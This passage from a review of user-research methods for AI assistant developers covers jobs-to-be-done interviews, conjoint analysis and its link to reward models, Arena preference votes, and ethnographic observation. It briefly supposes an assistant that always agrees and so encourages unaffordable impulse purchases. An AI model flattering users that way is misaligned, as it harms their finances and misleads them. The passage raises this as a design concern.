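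Ulwick compares this with an average of 17% for other methods, but that average combines 12 reports that measured different things. In one report, 1 in 300 new products significantly affected a company's growth, while in another, 59% of new products succeeded. The comparison therefore can't support his claim that his method makes innovation five times more predictable. The clients had also paid for the method, and nobody assigned similar companies to work without it. Product on Purpose's *Jobs To Be Done*, an unsigned practitioner guide, also reports finding no controlled study of whether thinking in terms of jobs leads to better product decisions.

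The evidence is better for some of the individual steps, which "voice of the customer" researchers also use. For *The Voice of the Customer* (1991), the working paper behind their 1993 article, Griffin and Hauser interviewed 30 people about coolers, picnic baskets and other ways to carry food. Seven analysts or teams extracted 220 distinct needs from the interviews. Twenty interviews were enough to find over 90% of those needs, and the researchers estimated with a statistical model that all 30 had uncovered about 90% of all needs, mentioned or not. For office equipment, two one-hour interviews found 51% of the needs and one two-hour focus group found 50%, so group discussion seemed to add nothing. People were no more likely to mention important needs than other needs, so a developer can't rank needs by how often people mention them.

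Griffin and Hauser also tested whether customers' ratings of how important their needs are predict which product concepts they prefer. A consumer-goods company wrote seven concepts, each promising an improvement on one main need. Ranking the needs by stated importance gave almost the same order as ranking the concepts by preference (a correlation of 0.96). Importance inferred from customers' satisfaction with their current product had a correlation of −0.14 with preference. This supports asking people directly, although the test covered only seven concepts in one product category, and the customers judged descriptions rather than products they had used.

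The satisfaction results are more worrying. The company's leading brand had been first in its market for over 20 years, yet it scored lower on satisfaction than many other brands. A small niche brand scored highest, probably because people rated only the brand they had chosen, and a niche brand needs to please only the few who choose it. The same bias could affect an opportunity survey of an assistant's current users. If the freelancers it served worst had already left, the needs that made them leave would look well met.

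### Drill, hole or shelf

The marketing professor Theodore Levitt told his students that people who buy a quarter-inch drill really want a quarter-inch hole. Christensen and colleagues suggest also asking why someone needs the hole. Perhaps they want to put up a shelf, to get books off the floor, because guests are coming. Each answer changes what the drill competes with. If the buyer wants a hole, the drill competes with other drills. If they want a shelf, it competes with adhesive hooks, if they want the books off the floor, with bookcases, and if they want to be ready for guests, with a cupboard to hide the books in.

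The method doesn't specify how large or small a job should be. In their guide *Jobs to be done*, Microsoft researchers North, Funk and Sipeeva call this choice one of the hardest parts. Asking "why" about a job leads to a larger one, and asking "how" leads to a smaller one. The researchers suggest large jobs for long-term planning, and a mixture of large and small ones for improving an existing product.

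The founders described the milkshake's job at different levels. Christensen said commuters wanted to make a dull drive more interesting. Ulwick says his research found that they wanted to "get breakfast on the go", and that the dull drive is only the circumstance in which they do it. He also objects to asking what people hire a milkshake for, because the question assumes that the answer involves a milkshake. He would ask what people are trying to do when they stop at the restaurant.

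If the researcher defines the translator's job as "write a payment reminder", the findings will point to better letters. "Get paid for finished work" points to invoicing software that detects late payments, and "have a steady income" points to help with finding more reliable clients. An assistant could work on all three, so the researcher's recommendation depends largely on how broadly they define the job. "Get paid for finished work" is probably the most useful definition here because it is broad enough to reveal the two-week delay and narrow enough for a freelancer to say whether the assistant helped.

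### One assistant, any number of jobs

Jobs-to-be-done researchers usually study products with a limited number of uses. *Jobs To Be Done*, by the user experience research firm UIE, points out that even a bank's website is difficult to study this way. One customer paid his bills there but moved money with the phone app, and he might also want to check a balance or find out whether he could afford a car. UIE concludes that the method can't help with most complex products unless a team applies it to one feature at a time. An AI assistant is much harder to study than a bank's website because people can type anything into it.

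Practitioners can reply that researchers should study the job rather than the product. A researcher can study how freelancers get paid without listing everything people do with an assistant. A developer still has to choose which jobs to study, and conversation logs can help with that. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each used a model to sort about a million conversations by work task, while Microsoft did the same with about 200,000. OpenAI also grouped its results into 24 categories.

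Interviewing 20 people in each of those categories would take 480 interviews. Griffin and Hauser put the full cost of an interview at $1,000–2,000 in 1991, mostly for analysts' time, so the total would be about $0.5–1 million at 1991 prices. That is more than most product teams could spend, but not much for a company that signs $500,000 annotation contracts. However, the estimate of 20 applies to fairly similar customers of one kind of product. An email chasing an unpaid invoice and a eulogy could both fall under "writing", but interviews about one would reveal little about the other.

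Language models are making some of this work cheaper. Timoshenko and colleagues report that, at the research firm they worked with, a fine-tuned model now turns customers' sentences into statements of need, while analysts still conduct the interviews and choose among the results. Anthropic has also used a model to conduct interviews. Strategyn says that desired outcomes are stable over time, so a good list should outlast any one product. That seems plausible for a need such as getting paid without losing a client. But satisfaction could change with each new model, so a developer would have to repeat the satisfaction half of the survey.

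Another difficulty is that people can't ask for abilities they don't know exist. Ulwick answers that they shouldn't have to, because customers know what they are trying to get done and finding a solution is the company's responsibility. The translator can say that she notices late payments too slowly without knowing that an assistant could watch her bank account. This answers only part of the objection, because Griffin and Hauser found that people often don't mention a need because they don't think anyone could realistically meet it. Their example is Attack, a concentrated Japanese detergent that took up far less space than ordinary powder. Few customers bring up such a need themselves, but most agree that it matters once someone points it out. The head of ChatGPT made a similar point in a 2025 interview, quoted in Refound's *Nick Turley*, when he said that a team will miss a great deal if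 it doesn't watch and listen to what people are doing.

Interviews sometimes uncover a job that a developer should hesitate to serve. *Beyond Tools* (2025), a study of heavy users of language models, describes people who consulted a model to feel confident about a choice they were already inclined to make. Two participants, describing impulse purchases, said, "I just wanted to hear those words from someone." In Christensen's terms, reassurance is a legitimate emotional job, and an assistant that always agreed would do it well. But such an assistant could also encourage people to buy things they can't afford, so the developer has to decide whether to provide that reassurance.

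### Use by developers of assistants

There is little public evidence that developers of assistants use either strand in full. Nie and colleagues at Meta label prompts by "job-to-be-done" only to help balance the training data. In *Doing UX research in the AI space*, part of its public handbook, the software company GitLab tells teams that build AI features to write down the user's problem in a format based on jobs to be done. A team that is moderately confident it understands the need may fill in the format from existing research and its own expertise, so a job statement isn't always based on user interviews. North and colleagues recommend the approach for Microsoft's products in general and don't discuss training an assistant. No major developer appears to have published an account of running switch interviews or an opportunity survey and then training a model on the results.

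## Conjoint analysis and the value of each feature of a response

An opportunity survey asks about one need at a time, so people can call every need important. In conjoint analysis, people compare options that differ in several ways at once, so they often have to give up one thing they like to get another. The method grew out of mathematical psychology, and marketing researchers have used it since the 1970s to study trade-offs such as whether buyers would accept a heavier laptop for longer battery life.

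### From choices to part-worths

A researcher starts by choosing *attributes*, the properties that vary between options, and the *levels* each attribute can take. Suppose a developer wants to know what freelancers value in a payment reminder. The attributes might be whether the assistant has checked the amount and due date against the invoice, whether its reply is long or short, and whether it asks a question first. Three attributes with two levels each give eight possible replies.

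Most studies have far more possible combinations of features than researchers could show participants. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, asked 957 women at a Chinese hospital to choose between imaginary health chatbots. The chatbots varied on six attributes, which could combine in 3,200 ways. The researchers picked 25 combinations that kept the attributes as independent of each other as possible. Each woman answered seven questions, and in each one she chose one of two chatbots or neither.

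The attributes have to vary independently. If most of the long replies were also checked, the researcher couldn't tell whether people who chose them wanted the length or the checking. Researchers also try to avoid questions with an obvious winner, because nearly everyone answers those the same way. Many use software to search for the set of questions that should give the most precise estimates, sometimes starting from the results of a pilot study.

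The researcher then assumes that how much a person likes an option, its *utility*, is a sum of *part-worths*, one for each attribute level, plus noise that stands for everything else that affected the choice. Suppose the freelancers' choices give these invented results:

| Attribute | Starting level | Other level | Part-worth of the other level | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Unchecked | Checked | +1.2 | 63% |
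| Length | Short | Long | +0.4 | 21% |
| Question | Doesn't ask | Asks first | −0.3 | 16% |

A checked, short reply that asks a question scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. An unchecked, long reply that doesn't ask scores 0.4. Under the usual assumption about the noise, the gap of 0.5 gives the share of people who would choose the checked reply:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62%

An attribute's relative importance is the difference between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of those differences for all the attributes. The relative importance of checking is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3), or 63%.

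These percentages depend heavily on which levels the researcher chose. If "long" meant 2,000 words rather than 300, the part-worth of length would probably change, and so would the importance of checking, even if users cared about checking as much as before. The percentages can also mislead if they leave out an attribute, as Wang and colleagues' percentages leave out price. Their paper reports that the usefulness of the information was the most important attribute, at 28%, followed by accuracy at 24%. But each extra yuan in the monthly price lowered utility by 0.095, so the full range of prices, from 0 to 20 yuan, was worth 1.9, more than any other attribute. Their total of 3.86 is too small to include that range. Including it would put price first, at about a third, and reduce usefulness to about 19%.

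A price attribute also lets researchers express part-worths in money. Wang and colleagues estimate that the women would pay an extra 11.45 yuan a month, about $1.60, for very practical information. A developer could use waiting time in the same way to estimate how many seconds people would wait for a checked answer.

Conjoint studies don't need many people. A common rule of thumb for the minimum is to multiply 500 by the largest number of levels any feature has, then divide by the number of questions per person and again by the number of options per question. With two levels, eight questions and two options, the minimum is 63 people, but a developer would need that many for each group it wanted to compare.

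### When tastes differ

A single set of part-worths describes an average person. In a *mixed logit*, the researcher assumes that each person has their own part-worths and estimates how those part-worths vary across the population. Suppose freelancers' part-worths for a long reply follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Then 31% of freelancers have a part-worth below zero, meaning they prefer short replies, even though the average freelancer prefers long ones.

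Asking each person several questions helps reveal differences between people that a single reward score can hide. For example, if a freelancer picks the short reply in all eight of her questions, it is fairly clear that she prefers short replies.

Part-worths also depend on how noisy the answers are. If one group answers carelessly, all its part-worths shrink towards zero, even if its tastes match everyone else's. It is therefore safer to compare groups by the ratios of their part-worths than by the part-worths themselves. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 such experiments and found that researchers rarely checked for this problem.

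### The same mathematics as a reward model

The 62% comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models, with the sum of part-worths in place of the reward model's score. A reward model is more flexible because its score can depend on anything in the text, but that score isn't broken down by feature, and developers train the model on whatever replies the assistant happened to write.

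Suppose every checked reply in a developer's data is long and every unchecked one is short. People with the part-worths in the table would choose the long, checked reply 83% of the time when neither reply asks a question. A reward model that assigned 1.6 points to length and none to checking would fit those votes perfectly. A designed study would also compare short, checked replies with long, unchecked ones. People with the part-worths in the table would choose the checked reply 69% of the time, while people who cared only about length would choose it 17% of the time.

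This kind of confusion is common in real preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that longer responses are overrepresented among the ones annotators choose, and that reward models learn length as a proxy for quality. It also describes work in which two corrections applied afterwards weakened the link between reward and length but made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the model's failure rate more than doubled. A designed study could estimate when people do want a longer answer.

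Researchers usually show the options in a conjoint study as a table of features, but people may read one or two rows and ignore the rest. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to write a short text for each combination of features, so that people react to prose instead. A developer could similarly have an assistant write actual reminder letters with specified features. Someone would still have to check the letters, because it is harder to vary one feature at a time in a text than in a laptop. Adding a due date may also make a letter sound firmer, and one clumsy phrase would affect everyone who saw that letter.

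Choices between tables and ratings of real replies also measure different things. In a table, the translator reads that the assistant has checked the facts, but in a real reply she sees an amount and a date, and a wrong date looks much like a right one. Her choices would show how much she values accuracy when she knows about it, while her ratings would depend on which errors she notices.

### What votes on Arena imply about taste

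The largest recent study of this kind, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), uses real replies. It fits a mixed logit to votes from Arena, a public website where people type a prompt and see replies from two anonymous, randomly chosen models. They can vote for one reply, call a tie or reject both. The study uses 128,317 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025, involving 105 models.

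For each reply they recorded thirteen features:

- length, reading ease, and the numbers of numbered lists, bulleted lists, headers and bold passages
- whether it contained a table, an emoji or a link
- whether its tone was positive or negative, and whether its wording was assertive or tentative

A language model also scored each reply's factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but mostly at the low end of the scale. A user with average tastes would choose a reply scored 7 for accuracy over an otherwise identical one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but would choose a perfect reply over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. A reply one standard deviation longer would win 60% of the time. So making a reply moderately longer would gain slightly more votes than removing a minor error.

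People may not have noticed minor errors, so we can't conclude that they don't care much about them. The accuracy scores are also imperfect. A second model graded a sample of the replies and agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middling or high 81% of the time, but it gave the same rating to only 46% of the replies the first had rated middling. Errors in the scores would tend to make accuracy look less important than it is.

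Users' preferences varied widely. The average user preferred replies with a table, but 42% of users preferred replies without one. Similarly, 46% disliked emoji and 9% preferred shorter replies. The model also estimates that 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy, although that figure depends on the researchers' assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers.

Fradkin and colleagues then asked how much a company could gain by acting on these tastes. They took replies from ten models to 4,916 prompts, simulated users with tastes drawn from their estimates, and compared several ways of choosing a reply. The baseline always chose the reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models for the average user.

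| How the company responds | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Picks the reply that suits the prompt and the average user | 54% |
| Gives each user one model for all prompts, based on known tastes | 55% |
| Picks the reply that suits both the prompt and the user | 65% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro the user's tastes in the prompt (on 100 prompts) | 68% |
| Picks from original and steered replies by six models (on 100 prompts) | 77% |

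Most of the gain came from knowing the user's tastes. After 40 simulated pairwise choices, the company had learned enough about them to win 60% of the time when it could pick from all ten replies. The method that picked replies to suit both prompt and user chose models that averaged 63 on an index of intelligence tests, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But some of the gain came from having ten replies to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, picking the best one for each user won 61% of the time. Generating ten replies to show one is also expensive. When the company had to choose a model before seeing any replies, its best realistic method, which used 40 past choices and the prompt, won only 54% of the time.

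Stating the user's tastes in the prompt looks more practical than picking from ten models, since it needs only one model and one reply. The researchers wrote up to four plain instructions for each simulated user, such as that the user likes concise answers or tables. But links accounted for 42% of the improvement over a fresh reply without instructions, and a link raises a reply's score in the preference model whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, stating tastes in the prompt would win 61% of the time and picking from ten models would win 64%.

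These are observational data. Arena assigned the models at random, but nobody varied the length or accuracy of the replies independently. Fradkin and colleagues adjust for lasting differences between models, but two replies from the same model can still differ in ways they didn't measure. A longer reply may be more complete, for example, and users may be voting for completeness. The researchers also collected no new votes to test the simulated results. They scored them with the same preference model that had supplied the users' tastes, so an error in that model would carry through to the win rates.

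Arena also rarely links votes cast by the same person, so the researchers can't tell lasting differences between users from changes in what one user wants. A translator may want a two-line answer about an invoice and a long one about tax law. Like the father buying milkshakes, she could look like two people with different tastes. If much of the variation comes from such changes, a company would gain less from remembering each user's past votes than the simulations suggest.

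### Designed experiments on chatbots

Researchers have also run conjoint studies of AI assistants, although most published ones are about health. Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026), in *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, chose their attributes with unusual care. They listed 24 possible attributes of a consultation, and 414 Americans repeatedly picked the most and least important from groups of four. The researchers kept the top two from each of three categories.

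In the main experiment, 268 people each answered eight questions about which of two chatbots they would choose for mental health advice. The six attributes could combine in 64 ways, and the researchers used a pilot study of 150 people to design 24 efficient questions. People most valued reflective listening, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said (a part-worth of 1.26), and an assessment covering several symptoms (1.25). Detailed explanation came next (0.83). People least valued help with a wide range of problems and advice (0.62), which was worth about half as much to them as reflective listening.

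The study provides less evidence about what users would give up for these features, because all six attributes described something most people would want more of, and none covered price, time or the effort of answering questions. Participants also saw only short labels such as "high scope", without definitions, so they may have interpreted the labels differently.

When people first ranked the 24 attributes, length of response finished sixth of the eight in its category, yet longer replies had a clear advantage in the Arena votes. The results may differ because the two studies covered different people and topics, and one asked about importance while the other recorded votes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) provides a better test because it compares the stated priorities of 1,396 participants with the same participants' ratings.

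*User Preferences on a Generative AI User Interface Through a Choice Experiment* (Yeon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 500 people about the interfaces of generative AI services. Respondents most valued having ten past generations saved, followed by references in footnotes. They showed no preference for a creative style, and the paper suggests this may be because they knew that these systems make things up. That is plausible, but they may equally have had no use for creative writing, and their choices don't show which explanation is right.

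None of these studies used its estimates to train an assistant. They are better evidence of what people look for when choosing a chatbot than of which reply would help them.

### Features that nobody listed

A conjoint study can measure only the attributes that its designers include. The freelancers' study would show how much they value checked facts, but it wouldn't reveal the translator's two-week delay in writing. Brauner argues that researchers make a theoretical commitment when they choose attributes, because they are claiming that these are the differences that matter.

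Researchers don't always choose attributes well. In the health experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, over a third of the attributes concerned ease of use, more than any other type, and many of these described how the system presents information. Yet effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 situations studied, while presentation was often the least important. Interviews could help by supplying the list of attributes to test.

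Adding up part-worths can also be wrong. In the invented example, asking a question always lowers the total by 0.3, but a question about whether the translator wants to keep her client may be welcome when the answer would change the letter and annoying when it wouldn't. Researchers can add terms for combinations of attributes, but they then need more questions or more people. Brauner's software allows at most six attributes, because adding more tires people and increases the required sample.

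### Choices with nothing at stake

Conjoint studies are usually hypothetical, as Schramm (2025) notes in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, so people don't have to buy the products they choose. To make the choices matter, researchers can use an *incentive-aligned* design, in which they draw one of a person's choices at random and the person has to buy that product.

People sometimes choose differently when their choices have real consequences. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a two-part review, describes an experiment in which people making hypothetical choices greatly overstated how likely they were to buy any steak, but showed no significant bias in how much more they would pay for a better one. If assistants are similar, a hypothetical study could estimate roughly the right trade-off between accuracy and length but overestimate how many people would use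 the assistant.

But the trade-offs can shift too. In food experiments covered by the same review, having to buy and eat the food made people respond more to information about taste and less to information about health risks. Similarly, people might favour careful, well-sourced answers in a survey but quick ones when they have a letter to send.

Incentive-aligned studies, in which choices have real consequences, have predicted later behaviour better than hypothetical ones. In research on a new music streaming service, they better predicted what the same people did five months after its launch. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) found a substantial improvement in predicting purchases of iPod packages. Hypothetical studies can still do well. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices, although a high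 rate is easier to reach when most people choose the same thing. Telling participants that their answers will influence a real decision is cheaper than incentive alignment, but the evidence on such messages is mixed, according to the second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021).

A carmaker can't build every combination in a survey, but an assistant can easily write any of the eight reminders. The developer could ask freelancers with a real unpaid invoice to make their eight choices, then draw one of those choices at random and give them the kind of reminder they picked, to send to their client. Arena is similar in that people see replies to their own prompts, but they don't have to use the reply they vote for.

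### A valued feature is still a means

Even perfect part-worths measure only which features people like. In the invented example, freelancers dislike clarifying questions, but a question might still help them get paid. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants whom the assistant had asked clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer and opened 1.1 sources per answer, compared with 81 seconds and 1.6 sources for the others.

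That could be good or bad for participants. The questions may have produced answers that needed less checking, or participants may have trusted the assistant too much after it seemed to take an interest. A part-worth of −0.3 reflects the annoyance of being asked, and perhaps some expected benefit, but researchers can't tell from it which of these happened.

A researcher could include the goal as an attribute, such as "the client pays within a week". Most freelancers would choose that over any amount of warmth or length, but the developer still wouldn't know which kind of letter gets a client to pay. Wang and colleagues' result for "very practical" information has the same weakness. A developer can tell an assistant to write shorter answers, but knowing that people want practical answers isn't enough to work out what would make an answer practical for them.

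Laddering after a few of the choices would help the developer interpret them. If the translator says she rejected the reply with a question because she had already told the assistant about her client, the developer learns that the assistant should use what she has said. She might welcome questions in other cases.

### Language models as respondents

Recruiting people is the slow part of conjoint research. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) estimates that a typical study of one product requires hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks. It proposes surveying perhaps a tenth as many people and using language models to simulate the rest.

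The evidence for simulated respondents is mixed. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) gave a language model access to individual Reddit users' past posts and had it answer as each user. They report that it predicted real users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy, and they used the method to estimate part-worths for computer monitors.

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha et al., 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers used five language models to replicate six published political studies, covering 13 experimental set-ups. They gave each simulated respondent a real participant's demographic details and the same choices. Overall, the models chose options with each attribute level about as often as people did, and they often got the direction of an effect right. They were much worse at predicting effect sizes and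 differences between groups, and none reproduced individuals' choices well enough to pass the researchers' test. Switching to another model often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would.

The two studies' results may differ because a person's own posts are a better guide to their tastes than their age or education. Hung and colleagues also deliberately used affordable models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best. However, the published results of the original studies may have been in the models' training data, which should have made the task easier.

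Matching the average would be least useful to a developer that wants to know how users differ. If simulated freelancers mostly repeated the majority view, the 31% who prefer short replies could disappear from the results. Training an assistant on a language model's guesses about people also risks circularity, because the developer is again using a model as the judge, even if the guesses are labelled as survey answers.

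Language models may be more useful before the survey starts. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old, favored smaller, sooner rewards over larger, later ones much more than people did. They suggest using models to propose factors that might explain people's choices and then testing those factors on people. Brauner accepts this as brainstorming but warns that a model may miss attributes specific to the field. A model might well suggest tone and length for the translator's letter but leave out the day she sends it.

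A developer could also run conjoint studies on the assistant itself. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models make travel choices on a user's behalf and estimated each model's implicit willingness to pay for features. They also tested the effect of giving the models the user's past choices. A developer could put the same conjoint questions to freelancers and to the assistant that acts for them, to see whether the assistant gives up accuracy for length more readily than they would.

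## Ethnographic observation and the study of conversation logs

A researcher who watches people work doesn't need to know in advance which details will matter. A survey designer might not think to ask which day the translator sends her reminder, but a researcher sitting beside her would see it. Designers borrowed this approach from ethnography, in which anthropologists spend months or years among people to learn how they understand their own activities. *Contextual inquiry* is a shorter version, in which a researcher watches each person and asks questions, often for only an hour or two.

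### From a visit to a statement of need

A few visits can't represent a whole population, so researchers usually pick people who differ in ways that could affect the work. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, studied software developers in Bangladesh who write code with AI tools. They chose developers who varied in seniority and in whether they mainly chatted with an assistant or handed whole tasks to an agent. After 11 sessions they were finding almost nothing new, so they watched three more people to check and stopped at 14. A study of freelancers might include some who never chase late payments, since they wouldn't appear in any set of payment reminders.

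Each of the 14 developers spent 45–60 minutes building a small web application with their usual tools, sharing their screen and thinking aloud. One researcher asked about decisions as they came up. Another took notes on seven subjects, including planning, prompting, checking and what the developer did when something failed. The researchers also kept the prompts, the screen recording and the code's change history. Partway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application, to see whether the developer understood the code they had accepted.

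Researchers analyse the notes using affinity diagramming. They break the notes into separate observations, group those that seem to belong together, and name each group. Latif and colleagues sorted 359 statements from the sessions, interviews and open survey answers into 28 small groups and then into seven themes, such as the cost of using AI and the burden of checking its work. Because the groups come from the notes, researchers can create a new group for an unexpected observation.

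Getting from a theme to a need takes one more inference. For freelancers, some invented notes might lead to needs like these:

| What the observer noted | Theme | Possible need |
|---|---|---|
| She rereads the client's last four emails before typing anything | Judging the client | Able to tell how firmly a client can be pressed |
| She looks for the payment terms and can't find them | Uncertain terms | Able to establish what the client agreed to |
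| She leaves the finished letter in her drafts folder | Reluctance to send | Able to ask for money without dreading the reply |

In a real study, each theme would combine notes from several people. The last row shows how much depends on interpretation. She may dread the reply, or just want the email to arrive during office hours. An observer can ask her on the spot, while she still remembers her reason.

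### Before and after the chat

Suppose the observer arrives as the translator checks her bank account and finds that the client still hasn't paid. She rereads his emails, asks the assistant to write a reminder, and picks reply A, the long, warm one. Then she deletes its first two paragraphs, moves the amount owed to the top and adds a due date. Her edited reminder is about as short as the one in reply B.

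The developer would record a vote for A, and a rater would see only the text of the two replies. The observer could ask why she chose a letter and then deleted half of it. If she says that cutting is easier than adding, A's length was useful to her as raw material, even though she would not have wanted the client to read all of it. A developer who trained the assistant to write finished letters in A's style would have misunderstood what she wanted.

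An hour's visit also misses what happens later. If she loses her nerve the next morning and phones the client instead, the observer won't know unless they come back or call her. The observer will also have left long before the client pays.

### Goals that form during the work

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that a plan guides people but doesn't determine what they do, because each step changes the situation in which they take the next one. Her argument about situated action is a reason to observe people even when they can describe their goals clearly. Shelby and colleagues apply it to AI assistants, whose users often refine their goals during a conversation.

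The translator might at first want only a polite payment reminder. While reading the draft, she notices that this is the client's third late payment and decides to ask for a deposit on future work. She would truthfully have said nothing about deposits if a researcher had interviewed her the week before, and a month later she might mistakenly remember having meant to ask for one all along.

This is a problem for any method that collects goals in advance. In an opportunity survey, she would rate the importance of needs before the situation that makes some of them important. A conjoint study relies on the assumption that her tastes stay the same from one question to the next. The problem is worst for narrow goals. Throughout, she wanted to be paid and to keep the client, and an interviewer could have learned that. But her idea of how to do it changed, and that was the part the assistant was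 helping with.

A longer study can follow such changes. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep diaries for four weeks about their health questions to language models and their visits to doctors. One woman asked two assistants about her inflamed ear and went to hospital at once when both recommended an examination. Another, who had thyroid cancer, used a model to compare three operations before her surgery. A third asked about diet, sleep and exercise every day while recovering from an operation. Of the 587 entries, 80 involved both a model and a clinician. In these, patients explained how they had dealt with any conflicting advice, which a chat transcript alone would often leave out.

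Diaries are cheaper than following people around, but they contain only what people choose to write. Cao and colleagues started with 42 participants, but seven dropped out and ten wrote entries too short or irrelevant to use. They also paid $1.50 for each entry about a consultation and nothing for days without one, which gave people a reason to consult a model more often.

### What observers saw in offices and clinics

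Latif and colleagues saw one participant accept code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the tokens to generate it. He planned to fix any bugs later. In a record of accepted code, this would look like approval. The researchers' separate survey of 116 developers found that about 40% paid some or all of the cost of their AI tools themselves, but it couldn't have shown that this led anyone to accept code they doubted.

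Another participant, with more than 14 years' experience, said AI was best suited to setting up a project's folders. He then spent longer reorganising the folders it made than people who had set theirs up by hand. A survey would have recorded his opinion but not the time he spent reorganising.

Latif and colleagues also found that teams write shared instruction files so that the AI follows their conventions. Their survey didn't ask about this, but six respondents mentioned such files in their free-text answers, so a good open question would probably have revealed the practice. The researchers therefore overstate their case when they conclude that it becomes visible only by watching people work. They also set the task themselves and watched by video call, so they saw little of the deadlines and colleagues that affect ordinary work.

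*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) studied software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Two researchers shadowed five family doctors in the Toronto area for up to four hours each. They recorded what people said, where the doctor looked, and what the doctor typed afterwards, and later asked about particular moments, such as why the doctor had changed a sentence in the draft. Twelve other doctors, who couldn't or didn't want to have observers in the clinic, demonstrated the software on screen instead.

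Fourteen of the 17 doctors said the software left out things that nobody had said aloud, such as what a patient was pointing at. Ten said it prompted them to explain their reasoning aloud, which helped patients follow it. A rater comparing two draft notes could not tell that a gesture was missing from both. However, Huang and colleagues say their findings come mostly from the interviews, so the study is better evidence for asking people about specific events than for only watching them.

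### Cost, influence and privacy

Fieldwork takes a lot of time for each person studied. Two researchers who together follow five doctors for up to four hours each could spend 40 working hours in clinics before analysing anything. Studies stay small as a result, so a theme that appears in 10 of 14 sessions may be much rarer or more common among users in general.

A survey can follow up on what fieldwork finds. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026) spent six months studying 17 developers at one Italian software company through observation, interviews and surveys. They used what they learned to design a survey of 154 developers at small and medium-sized companies across Italy. Latif and colleagues surveyed people first, which is partly why they didn't ask about the instruction files.

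People may also behave differently when someone is watching. A developer who normally skims the AI's code might read every line with two researchers on the call. *Configuration Work* (2025) reports that many workers conceal or play down their use of AI when asked about it, especially where their employer discourages it. The study's researchers therefore invited workers into a studio to examine the situations in which they used AI, trading some realism for candour.

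Different observers can also draw different conclusions from the same notes. When two of Latif's team independently assigned the 359 statements to themes, their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They point out that consistent labelling doesn't prove the themes are right. Another safeguard is a *member check*, in which researchers take their interpretation back to the people they observed. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), which studied the use of language models to analyse what students say in lessons, used four member checks with school students, along with seven classroom visits. The field notes recorded aspects of the room and of the students' relationships that the language-model analysis missed. Chat transcripts are likely to have similar gaps.

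Privacy is harder to protect in person than in a survey, because other people are often involved. The translator can agree to a visit, but her client hasn't agreed to let a stranger read his emails. In Huang's study, each clinic had to approve the visit and each patient had to consent. The researchers left the room whenever a patient refused, so they may have missed some of the most sensitive appointments.

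### Dourish's objection

Some ethnographers would object to using fieldwork to produce specifications. Dourish (2006), in *Implications for design*, observed that people often treat ethnography as a way to generate requirements for a system, and judge a study by the design recommendations at the end. He argued that this may miss what is valuable about ethnography. According to notes on his talk reproduced by Nova (2006) in *Notes from Paul Dourish presentation at CHI*, fieldwork is usually seen as a way to find problems for designers to fix, but Dourish preferred to look more broadly at how people adapt and repurpose technology. Dourish (2009) later wrote that ethnography transforms design by reframing how design relates to use, rather than by supplying better data.

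A developer who wanted field notes only to improve its training data would be doing what Dourish criticised. Suppose observers found that many freelancers never send the letters and instead use them to rehearse an awkward phone call. Summarising that finding as "write shorter letters" would miss that the developer had been measuring the quality of the wrong thing. Dourish's objection suggests that a developer should use fieldwork to reconsider what to measure before using it to train an assistant.

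### Conversation logs as a substitute

Developers already have records of what people type, far more than any team of observers could collect. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) analysed about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat and found that writing was the most common kind of use. Logs also don't depend on people's memories or on how they like to describe themselves. Anthropic has found that its users' accounts of how they work with AI differ from its usage logs.

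To make sense of so many conversations, researchers need categories. Shelby and colleagues built their *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* partly by hand. Three researchers read 200 conversations and noted what users were asking for, and then did the same with another 200. One of them read 499 more. The team compared the results with earlier research and arranged them in three levels, with the 57 types of request grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes. Four modes cover tasks:

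- finding information
- processing information
- getting guidance or having something done
- creating content

The other two are social interaction and "meta-conversation", in which users manage the exchange itself.

The translator's request for a reminder is content creation. If she adds that the client takes offence easily, or complains that the draft is too long, she is managing the conversation. A developer can learn more about her goal from those remarks than from the request, but would miss them by sorting conversations only by topic.

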